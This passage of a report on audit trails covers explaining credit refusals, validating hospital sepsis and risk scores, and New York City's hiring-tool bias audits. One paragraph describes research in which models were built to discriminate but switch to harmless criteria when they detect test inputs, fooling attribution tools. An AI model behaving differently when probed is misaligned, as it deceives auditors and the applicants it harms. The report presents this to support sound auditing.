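| Reasons, and the method that selected them | Debts and length of credit history | Staff have to invent reasons afterwards |
| Override | None: the officer confirmed the refusal | Nobody knows whether a person or the score decided |

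The recorded inputs should include which assessments the application went through. For a time, Goldman gave a second assessment to some applicants who had little or no credit history and had failed the ordinary one. With their permission, Apple supplied their past device purchases and the payment methods it had on file, and Goldman could then approve a limit of up to $2,500. Goldman ended the programme because the extra data did not make its decisions more accurate. If a participant's file contained only the credit report, it would omit the Apple data used in the final decision.

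Rerunning the score later can't replace these records. If Reyes pays off a credit card in April, her points for debt might rise from 30 to 52 and her total from 180 to 202. A complaint handler who ran the score on her June credit file would see an approval and might wrongly conclude that the lender made a mistake in March. If the lender had meanwhile raised the pass mark to 210, the same rerun would produce a refusal, but for a reason that did not apply in March.

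Credit data change quickly. The Department noted that scores fluctuate as people borrow and repay, and that credit bureaus don't all hold the same information. It also cited a 2013 Federal Trade Commission finding that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. If Reyes gets an error corrected, the lender should keep both the faulty file and the corrected one, because it based its refusal on the faulty file.

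Within days of the complaints, Goldman reviewed the credit files of the entrepreneur's wife and the Apple co-founder's wife again and raised both limits to match their husbands'. The report gives no reason for the increases. New data could hardly have closed a twentyfold gap so fast, so the bank probably used its discretion. A proper override entry would record that, so that a later reader would not take the higher limit as proof that the original calculation was wrong.

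### Reason codes in a points score

A *reason code* is a short stated ground for a decision, such as a high debt-to-income ratio. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the US rule about refusal notices, describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a points score to find these reasons. The lender can subtract the applicant's points on each factor from the average for people who only just passed, or from the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short.

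With invented averages, Reyes's points look like this:

| Factor | Reyes | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 45 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 60 | 62 | 20 | 22 |
| Payment record | 70 | 60 | 70 | None | None |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 38 | 45 | None | 5 |
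| Total | 180 | 203 | 237 | | |

The applicant's main problem is her short credit history when she is compared with those who just passed, but her debt when she is compared with all applicants. Both answers are arithmetically correct, and the commentary allows both methods. A letter that gave two reasons would list the same two either way, but if it gave only one, that reason would depend on the comparison group. The lender should therefore choose a method in advance and record it, so that staff don't pick whichever reason is less awkward.

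### When the inputs interact

In a points-based score, a short credit history lowers Reyes's score by the same number of points however much she owes. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. For example, high debt and a short history might each raise the predicted risk sharply on their own, but together raise it only slightly more than either does alone.

Suppose such a model gives scores out of 100 and the pass mark is 65. A typical applicant scores 90 and Reyes scores 48. To find out why, the lender's analysts start with the typical applicant's values and substitute Reyes's own, in every combination:

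| Values taken from Reyes | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Debt | 60 |
| Credit history | 66 |
| Recent applications | 80 |
| Debt and credit history | 58 |
| Debt and recent applications | 50 |
| Credit history and recent applications | 56 |
| All three | 48 |

An *attribution method* divides the 42-point gap, or some part of it, among the inputs. One common method takes Reyes's actual case and resets one input at a time to its typical value. Her score is 48, and resetting her debt raises it by 8 points, resetting her credit history by 2, and resetting her recent applications by 10. By this method, the main reason for her refusal is that she recently applied for too much credit.

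Another common method uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. The analysts add Reyes's values one at a time, note how much each lowers the score, and average the results over every possible order. Her debt lowers the score by 30 points in the half of the orders where it comes before her credit history, and by 8 points in the other half, where her short history has already lowered the score.

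Debt: (30 + 8) ÷ 2 = 19

Credit history: (24 + 2) ÷ 2 = 13

Recent applications: 10 in every order

These add up to 42, the whole gap. Debt is now the main reason and recent applications come last, although the model, the applicant and the data are the same. Resetting inputs one at a time gives little weight to debt and credit history because when the analysts remove only the high debt, the short history still keeps the score low, and vice versa.

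Both rankings are valid. The reset method measures how changing one factor would have affected Reyes's result, and the Shapley method divides the difference between her result and a typical applicant's among the factors. The CFPB's commentary has no rule for choosing between them. It describes two methods and allows others that produce substantially similar results, but the two it describes require a separate score for each factor, which this model doesn't have.

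Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared popular attribution methods on several data sets, including German credit records, and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work, and they had no agreed way to resolve them.

An attribution can also be false. To calculate one, software typically feeds the model artificial applicants, such as one with Reyes's debts and somebody else's credit history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), named after two widely used attribution programs. They built models that discriminated against real people but switched to harmless criteria when they detected an artificial case. The programs then often reported a harmless input as the main reason. Because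 these models were built to deceive, the result is little evidence of how often honest lenders' explanations are wrong. But an auditor who suspects a lender shouldn't rely on stored attributions alone. She also needs the inputs and results of real decisions, which the New York investigators used.

### The US rules in late 2026

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses a consumer, the notice must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If Reyes's letter of 5 March had told her she could ask for reasons instead of giving them, her right to ask would have expired on 4 May, before she complained.

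The lender must give the principal reasons for a refusal. It may not just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must include a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. A lawful letter to Reyes could list "length of credit history" without telling her that hers was too short or by how much.

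A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used in the refusal and the key factors that lowered that score. The lender can't give these factors in place of its own reasons, because they may not have decided the application.

The stated reasons must also accurately describe what the lender considered or scored. This is hard to guarantee with the language model in the original example. The model wrote that Reyes's debts were too high for her income, but this explanation, like an agent's written reasoning, may not match what drove the output. The lender could test it by running the stored application through the same model version many times, first with lower debts and then with different decisions on the three past cases. If lowering the debts made little difference to the result but changing the past decisions did, the letter gave the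 wrong reason.

When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was inconclusive and a person then refused the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages. The commentary doesn't mention language models, but the same logic suggests that the lender must know whether the loan officer assessed Reyes's file herself or only confirmed the model's answer. The word "confirmed" in a log isn't enough to establish this. An entry listing the documents the officer opened and her own grounds for the decision would be better evidence.

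In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two pieces of guidance on these notices, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03, in the text reproduced by Compliance Alliance, warned that overly broad or vague reasons break the law. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains in the regulation and its commentary, with no exception for complicated models, so the withdrawal matters less than it might seem. NCLC (2025), a US consumer law organisation, advises lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

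The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a rule of 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims under the federal credit regulation. If New York's regression had found that a neutral policy at Goldman hurt women, that finding alone would no longer establish a violation of the regulation. Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms sued over the rule in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The CFPB's summary mentions no change to refusal notices. Another rule, issued on 1 May, dropped the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, which makes the lender's own files more important as evidence.

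Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, the lender must keep Reyes's file beyond the usual 25 months if it learns that it is under investigation or receives notice of a lawsuit. The file must include any recorded information that the lender used to evaluate her application, which on a natural reading covers the three past cases. The rule doesn't mention the model version, the score or the threshold by name, so a lender might argue that it can comply without keeping all of them.

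Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, a lender that decides mechanically, using only items entered into a computer, may keep just those items. It also need not keep a paper copy of a document that its system can regenerate. These allowances are sensible for a fixed formula and a standard letter, but would be dangerous for a language model because its output can vary.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct errors. A bank could not reliably show customers this data unless it had saved the inputs. Reyes's case would raise another difficulty, because the model's input includes three past cases that contain other people's financial details.

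### What an explanation must convey in the EU

In the European Union's leading case on explaining credit refusals, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the refusal made no sense to her. An Austrian court held that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to do in practice.

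The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, because she couldn't follow it. A full description of every step is not sufficient either, according to Thomas Helbing's summary of the judgment, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

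This requires more than the US notice does, since a phrase such as "length of credit history" doesn't explain how the lender used the information. But the EU right covers only automated decisions, whereas the US rule also covers refusals by people. A European lender might argue that the right doesn't apply to Reyes's case because the loan officer confirmed the decision. The record of what the officer did would then be important evidence.

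The Court suggested that an organisation could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the points score, the lender could write that Reyes was 20 points short and that lower debts alone could have made up the difference. For the model with interacting inputs, it could write that typical debts alone would have raised her score from 48 to 56, still below the pass mark, but that typical debts and fewer recent applications would have raised it to 66. The lender gets these results by running the model, so they don't depend on a choice of attribution method. It still has to choose which changes to describe. For example, typical debts and a longer credit history would have raised her score to 80, but she can do little to lengthen her history quickly.

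An organisation can no longer decide for itself whether trade secrets justify withholding an explanation. If it believes that an explanation would reveal them, or would expose other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, this is a problem for section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act.

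In the Apple Card case, the regulator saw the bank's reasons but could only encourage it to give customers with low limits more information. Under the EU ruling, by contrast, an authority or court can decide that the applicant must see part of the protected material. A European lender in the same position as Reyes's lender would have to be able to produce that material, including anything held by its model's supplier.

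## Linking predictions to outcomes: two hospital risk scores

A lender can accurately explain why it refused a loan to someone who would have repaid it. To find out how often that happens, it has to store the *outcome*, meaning what happened after the decision, alongside the decision. A log of inputs and outputs records what a model predicted but not whether the prediction was right. Hospitals have been a good place to compare predictions with outcomes, because they usually keep recording patients' health after a model has scored them.

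### A score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The study's data included the program's inputs and scores, along with later costs and health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the extra help.

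The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. If the hospital had stored cost as its only outcome, its records would have shown an accurate and apparently fair model.

The researchers compared the scores with patients' illnesses instead. At the cut-off for extra help, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient with five conditions might therefore have the same medical costs, and so get the same score, as a White patient with four.

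Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would rise to 46.5% if Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill.

The program did not use race as an input, so a reviewer with only the model's log could not have made this comparison. The hospital recorded race separately, and the researchers could link those records to the scores. Annual bias audits depend on the same kind of link.

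*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. However, the developer found the same pattern in its national data on about 3.7 million patients. When the researchers and the developer tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. The main fault was the choice of outcome, so an audit trail should state what the model predicts and what its users take that to mean.

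### What 1,000 logged predictions can reveal

The second case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so many hospitals run software that scores patients repeatedly and alerts staff when a score reaches a set threshold.

Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 stays, notes whether each one triggered an alert, and later adds whether the patient developed sepsis:

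| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| No alert | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Without outcomes, the hospital would have only the 200 and the 800 in the last column. With them, it can work out two measures:

Share of true cases caught (*sensitivity*): 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

Share of alerts that were right (*positive predictive value*): 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

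The hospital needs to know both the share of cases the model catches and the share of its alerts that are right, because a model that raised an alert for everybody would catch every case, but only 5% of its alerts would be right. The share of all predictions that were correct is a poor substitute, because it is 81% here, while a model that never raised an alert would score 95%.

Researchers also use a measure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. A hospital can calculate AUROC only if it stores the scores as well as the alerts.

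### Epic's sepsis model, 2021 to 2026

Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

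Staff had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the cases the model caught, so it pointed to something they might have overlooked in about 7% of all sepsis cases. The researchers could calculate this only because the hospital had recorded when patients received antibiotics.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alerts, would suit doctors and nurses. That is true, but a higher threshold can't catch more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The definition of sepsis better explains part of the gap between the two sets of results. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An outcome field containing only "sepsis: yes" would not show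 which definition was used.

Other evaluations of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One suspected weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a locally trained model that uses a clinical definition, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals using it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

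Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better on every measure at every site, but its results varied a good deal:

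| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would probably miss far more than 40% of its cases. Each site had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so logging only "version 2" would not identify the model precisely enough.

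The last row matters because the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without one. The 60% at Michigan therefore applies to only about 70% of sepsis cases. If the excluded patients were counted as missed, the model would have caught roughly 42% of all sepsis cases there.

The number of false alerts also depends on what the hospital counts. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues counted each prediction separately and found that staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the total but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

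### When the alert changes the outcome

A hospital that stores outcomes can still misjudge its model, because staff act on the alerts and change the outcomes. Suppose that alerts in the invented hospital prompt early treatment, which prevents sepsis in 10 of the 30 patients whom the model correctly flagged. The records would then show those 10 as false alerts, making the model look less accurate than it was.

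The error can also run the other way. Under Sepsis-3, researchers identify a suspected infection from orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the patient then counts as a sepsis case. If this happened to 10 of the 170 patients with false alerts, the model would look better than it is:

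| What happens after the alerts | Recorded sepsis cases | Share caught | Share of alerts that look right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore them | 50 | 60% | 15% |
| Treatment prevents 10 cases | 40 | 50% | 10% |
| Extra orders create 10 apparent cases | 60 | 67% | 20% |

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that extra orders may have inflated their results, but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new model arrived, and that all four sites already had alerts from the old one. The second point is more convincing than the steady rate, because 10 prevented cases and 10 apparent ones would cancel out and leave the total at 50.

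A hospital can reduce the problem by logging what staff did after each alert and when. The times of the first antibiotic, blood culture and lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) show whether staff already suspected sepsis. When Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff for predictions earlier, to the first of these orders, the new model's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, its median lead over staff ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

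These times can't show what would have happened without the alert. If a flagged patient gets antibiotics and stays well, the treatment may have prevented sepsis, or she might not have developed it anyway. To distinguish these explanations, a hospital would have to show staff the alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients and compare that group with the rest. Tarabichi and colleagues did something similar in an emergency department in 2022. All 598 patients received the usual sepsis care, and for about half, staff also saw a warning and a pharmacist received a notification. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other.

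Such a trial is easier to justify before a hospital relies on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both models silently, but the four health systems depended on them for patient care.

### People who have no outcome

The gap is more complete for Dana Reyes's lender, which will never see whether she would have repaid the $12,000 because it didn't lend her the money. If it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 default, it knows the default rate among those it approved is 5%, but it has no such figure for the 300 it refused, even if it keeps every input, score and reason.

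Hospitals have a less obvious version of the same problem. Wong and colleagues could count only sepsis cases in which staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised was recorded as not having it. In the invented hospital, if 10 of the 780 patients in the "no alert, no sepsis" box had unrecognised sepsis, the model caught 30 of 60 cases. Its true sensitivity would be 50%, but the sensitivity calculated from the log would still be 60%. When nobody has checked for sepsis, a blank or "unknown" in the outcome field is more accurate than "no".

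*Overrides*, in which a person departs from the model's output, fill some of the gap. If a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model would have refused, the lender eventually learns whether that person repaid. But officers presumably make exceptions for people who look promising, so these applicants' repayment record would overstate how likely the rest of the refused group was to repay. Appeals are similarly biased towards people with the time and confidence to complain. The log should therefore include the reason for each override or appeal and its result.

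Even so, these records can expose a serious problem. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports figures from a US government pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, will approve a treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review raised that to 84%. Reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the cases the AI had not approved (22 out of every 38). This reversal rate is more troubling because the companies supplying the AI earn part of their pay from savings on denials. However, it measures only how often reviewers disagreed with the AI, and reviewers can be wrong too. Finding out whether the treatments were needed would require following the patients.

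The lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants who fall just short of the pass mark and recording who repays. It would have to accept some losses, and it would learn little about people far below the mark. It would also have to record how it chose the sample, or a later reviewer might mistake these loans for errors or favours.

### The federal rules on predictive health software

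A hospital that buys a risk score needs to know what outcome the developer used and how it tested the model. US federal rules have required many developers to supply this information, but the requirement is about to end.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health-record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Under a rule that ONC (2024) issued in January 2024, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with certified software must give users 31 *source attributes*, which are standard items of information about the tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The items include the training data, fairness tests, outside validation,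 performance figures and maintenance schedule. They also include the tool's funder, intended uses and unsuitable uses, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule also requires developers to manage the tool's risks.

In October 2026 ONC removed both duties in a rule called HTI-5. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the congressional audit office (GAO), gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date for most of the rule, and Nonalgorithmic gives the same date for these two changes. The 2024 requirements apply until then.

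ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, which drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others.

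Most public comments on the model information opposed removing it. Some said that its main readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. That objection seems right. A nurse responding to an alert doesn't need a description of the training data, but a purchasing committee would have had good reason to test Epic's first model locally if it had learned that the model defined sepsis by billing codes. The published information could not have replaced that test, because the Michigan results contradicted the developer's own performance figures.

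The FDA doesn't review many of the decision-support tools built into health records, so the discrimination rule is the main remaining federal safeguard for them. The rule might well apply to a score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but it would be harder to use against a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group.

Some logging requirements remain under the final HTI-5 rule. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* lists audit reports and the auditing of actions on health information among the criteria that ONC had proposed to drop. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule kept the basic privacy and security requirements. The logging requirements help a hospital trace who opened or changed a patient's record, but they do not require it to link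 an alert to the patient's outcome.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 items will generally have to write them into its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. It would be sensible to ask for the raw scores, the thresholds and the exact definition of the outcome in the same contract, because the hospital cannot check the developer's figures against its own patients without them.

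## Bias audits: New York City's hiring law

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in a hospital risk score only because they could link each score to the patient's race. Employers in New York City need a similar link for some of their hiring software. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires them to have an independent auditor calculate every year how often the software favours applicants of each sex and race, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

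### Which tools the law covers and what employers must publish

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*, meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

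An employer that interviews the 50 applicants with the highest software scores is therefore covered. Another employer could buy the same software, tell its recruiters to give the score and the applicant's work history equal weight, and fall outside the law. To check whether recruiters followed that instruction, an inspector would need records of how they used the scores, such as how often they interviewed low-scoring applicants or rejected high-scoring ones. She couldn't learn this by examining the software.

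The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the supplier or have a financial interest in either. An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. The jobs section of the employer's website must show the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool and a summary of the results. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The summary must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

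Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using a tool, with instructions for requesting a different selection process, though employers don't have to offer one. Wright and colleagues give the penalty as $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### Calculating an impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor makes two calculations:

Selection rate = number selected from a group ÷ number of applicants in that group

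Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for jobs, and the software picks 120 of the men and 60 of the women for interview:

Men: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%

Women: 60 ÷ 300 = 20%

Impact ratio for women: 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67

The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations such as Black women and Asian men. The combinations are necessary because a tool could select men and women at the same rate, and Black and White applicants at the same rate, and still reject Black women unusually often.

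Some tools give every candidate a score and leave the employer to decide how high is high enough. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, which half of them exceed, and uses a *scoring rate* in place of the selection rate:

Scoring rate = number in a group who score above the median ÷ number in that group

Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

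In one of DCWP's hypothetical examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

The median is a poor guide to who gets interviewed if the employer interviews only the best-scoring candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 15 are men and five are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The employer's audit trail should therefore include the scores and the cut-off it used for each job.

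### What the four-fifths rule means

Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8, a threshold from the *four-fifths rule* in US federal guidelines. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, another name for disparate impact. The women's ratio in the example, 0.67, is well below the threshold.

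The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls the 0.8 threshold "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't rule it out. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and continue using the tool without violating that law, though it might be violating others.

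The rule of thumb also ignores the number of applicants. In another of DCWP's examples, the software selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A tool that selected 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,125 of 5,000 women would pass with a ratio of 0.85, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large with so many applicants.

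DCWP lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This avoids alarm over ratios based on one or two applicants. The exemption mostly affects Indigenous applicants. Wright and colleagues found that auditors used it to omit 20% of the impact ratios in the reports they studied. Combining several years of data would be better for small groups, if the tool had stayed the same.

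The federal government's commitment to this kind of evidence is now in doubt. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The CFPB removed the equivalent test from its credit rule the same year.

### When the applicant's sex is unknown

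Suppose another 100 people applied for the jobs in the first example without stating their sex, and the software selected 40 of them. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports a ratio of 0.67. Who they were could change the result completely:

| The 100 applicants with no recorded sex | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 30% | 20% | 0.67 for women |
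| All women | 30% | 25% | 0.83 for women |
| All men | 32% | 20% | 0.63 for women |
| The 40 selected were men, the 60 rejected were women | 36% | 17% | 0.46 for women |
| The 40 selected were women, the 60 rejected were men | 26% | 29% | 0.89 for men |

If all 100 applicants of unknown sex were women, the tool would pass the four-fifths test it seemed to fail. The last two rows are unlikely, but they show the limits of what the data allow. It would be unsafe to assume that these 100 applicants resemble the others, because the software selected 40% of them, a higher rate than for either known group.

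Someone who reads only the published summary knows even less, because DCWP requires the employer to state how many applicants had no recorded sex or race, but not how many of those applicants the software selected. The reader would see the 100 but not the 40, and could work out only the first of these rows. The employer could publish the second number with no extra work.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), from the ACLU and three universities, collected all the bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

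For each group, they assumed that every unidentified applicant belonged to it, and that the tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

Lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

Highest possible rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

For the women in the example, the lowest rate is 60 ÷ 400, or 15%, and the highest is 160 ÷ 400, or 40%. Dividing these by the men's 30% gives ratios of 0.50 and 1.33. By the same calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, that share fell to 28%. Even 28% is high enough that readers shouldn't trust a ratio without knowing how many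 people it leaves out.

An employer can reduce the gap by asking applicants for their sex and race on a separate form that recruiters can't see, and storing the answers under the same applicant number as the score. Some people will decline, so the record should distinguish "declined to answer" from "not asked". Storing these answers creates a privacy risk, and EU law has special rules on using sensitive data to detect bias.

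### What employers published

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

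These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition, or may send its notices by email. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, since most of the employers had hired Cornell students.

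Requiring employers to keep a dated statement about their hiring tools would largely solve this problem. It would list the tools they use, how much weight each has, and why the law does or doesn't apply. Employers would have to write it even if they concluded they were exempt. Inspectors, who now find only a missing page, could then dispute the reasoning.

The audits that employers did post probably give too favourable a picture. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. In a companion study, however, people who work for audit firms said that many hiring tools, possibly most, fail the four-fifths test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. Employers have a motive to withhold low ratios, because posting them could help someone sue. The fine for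 not posting is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

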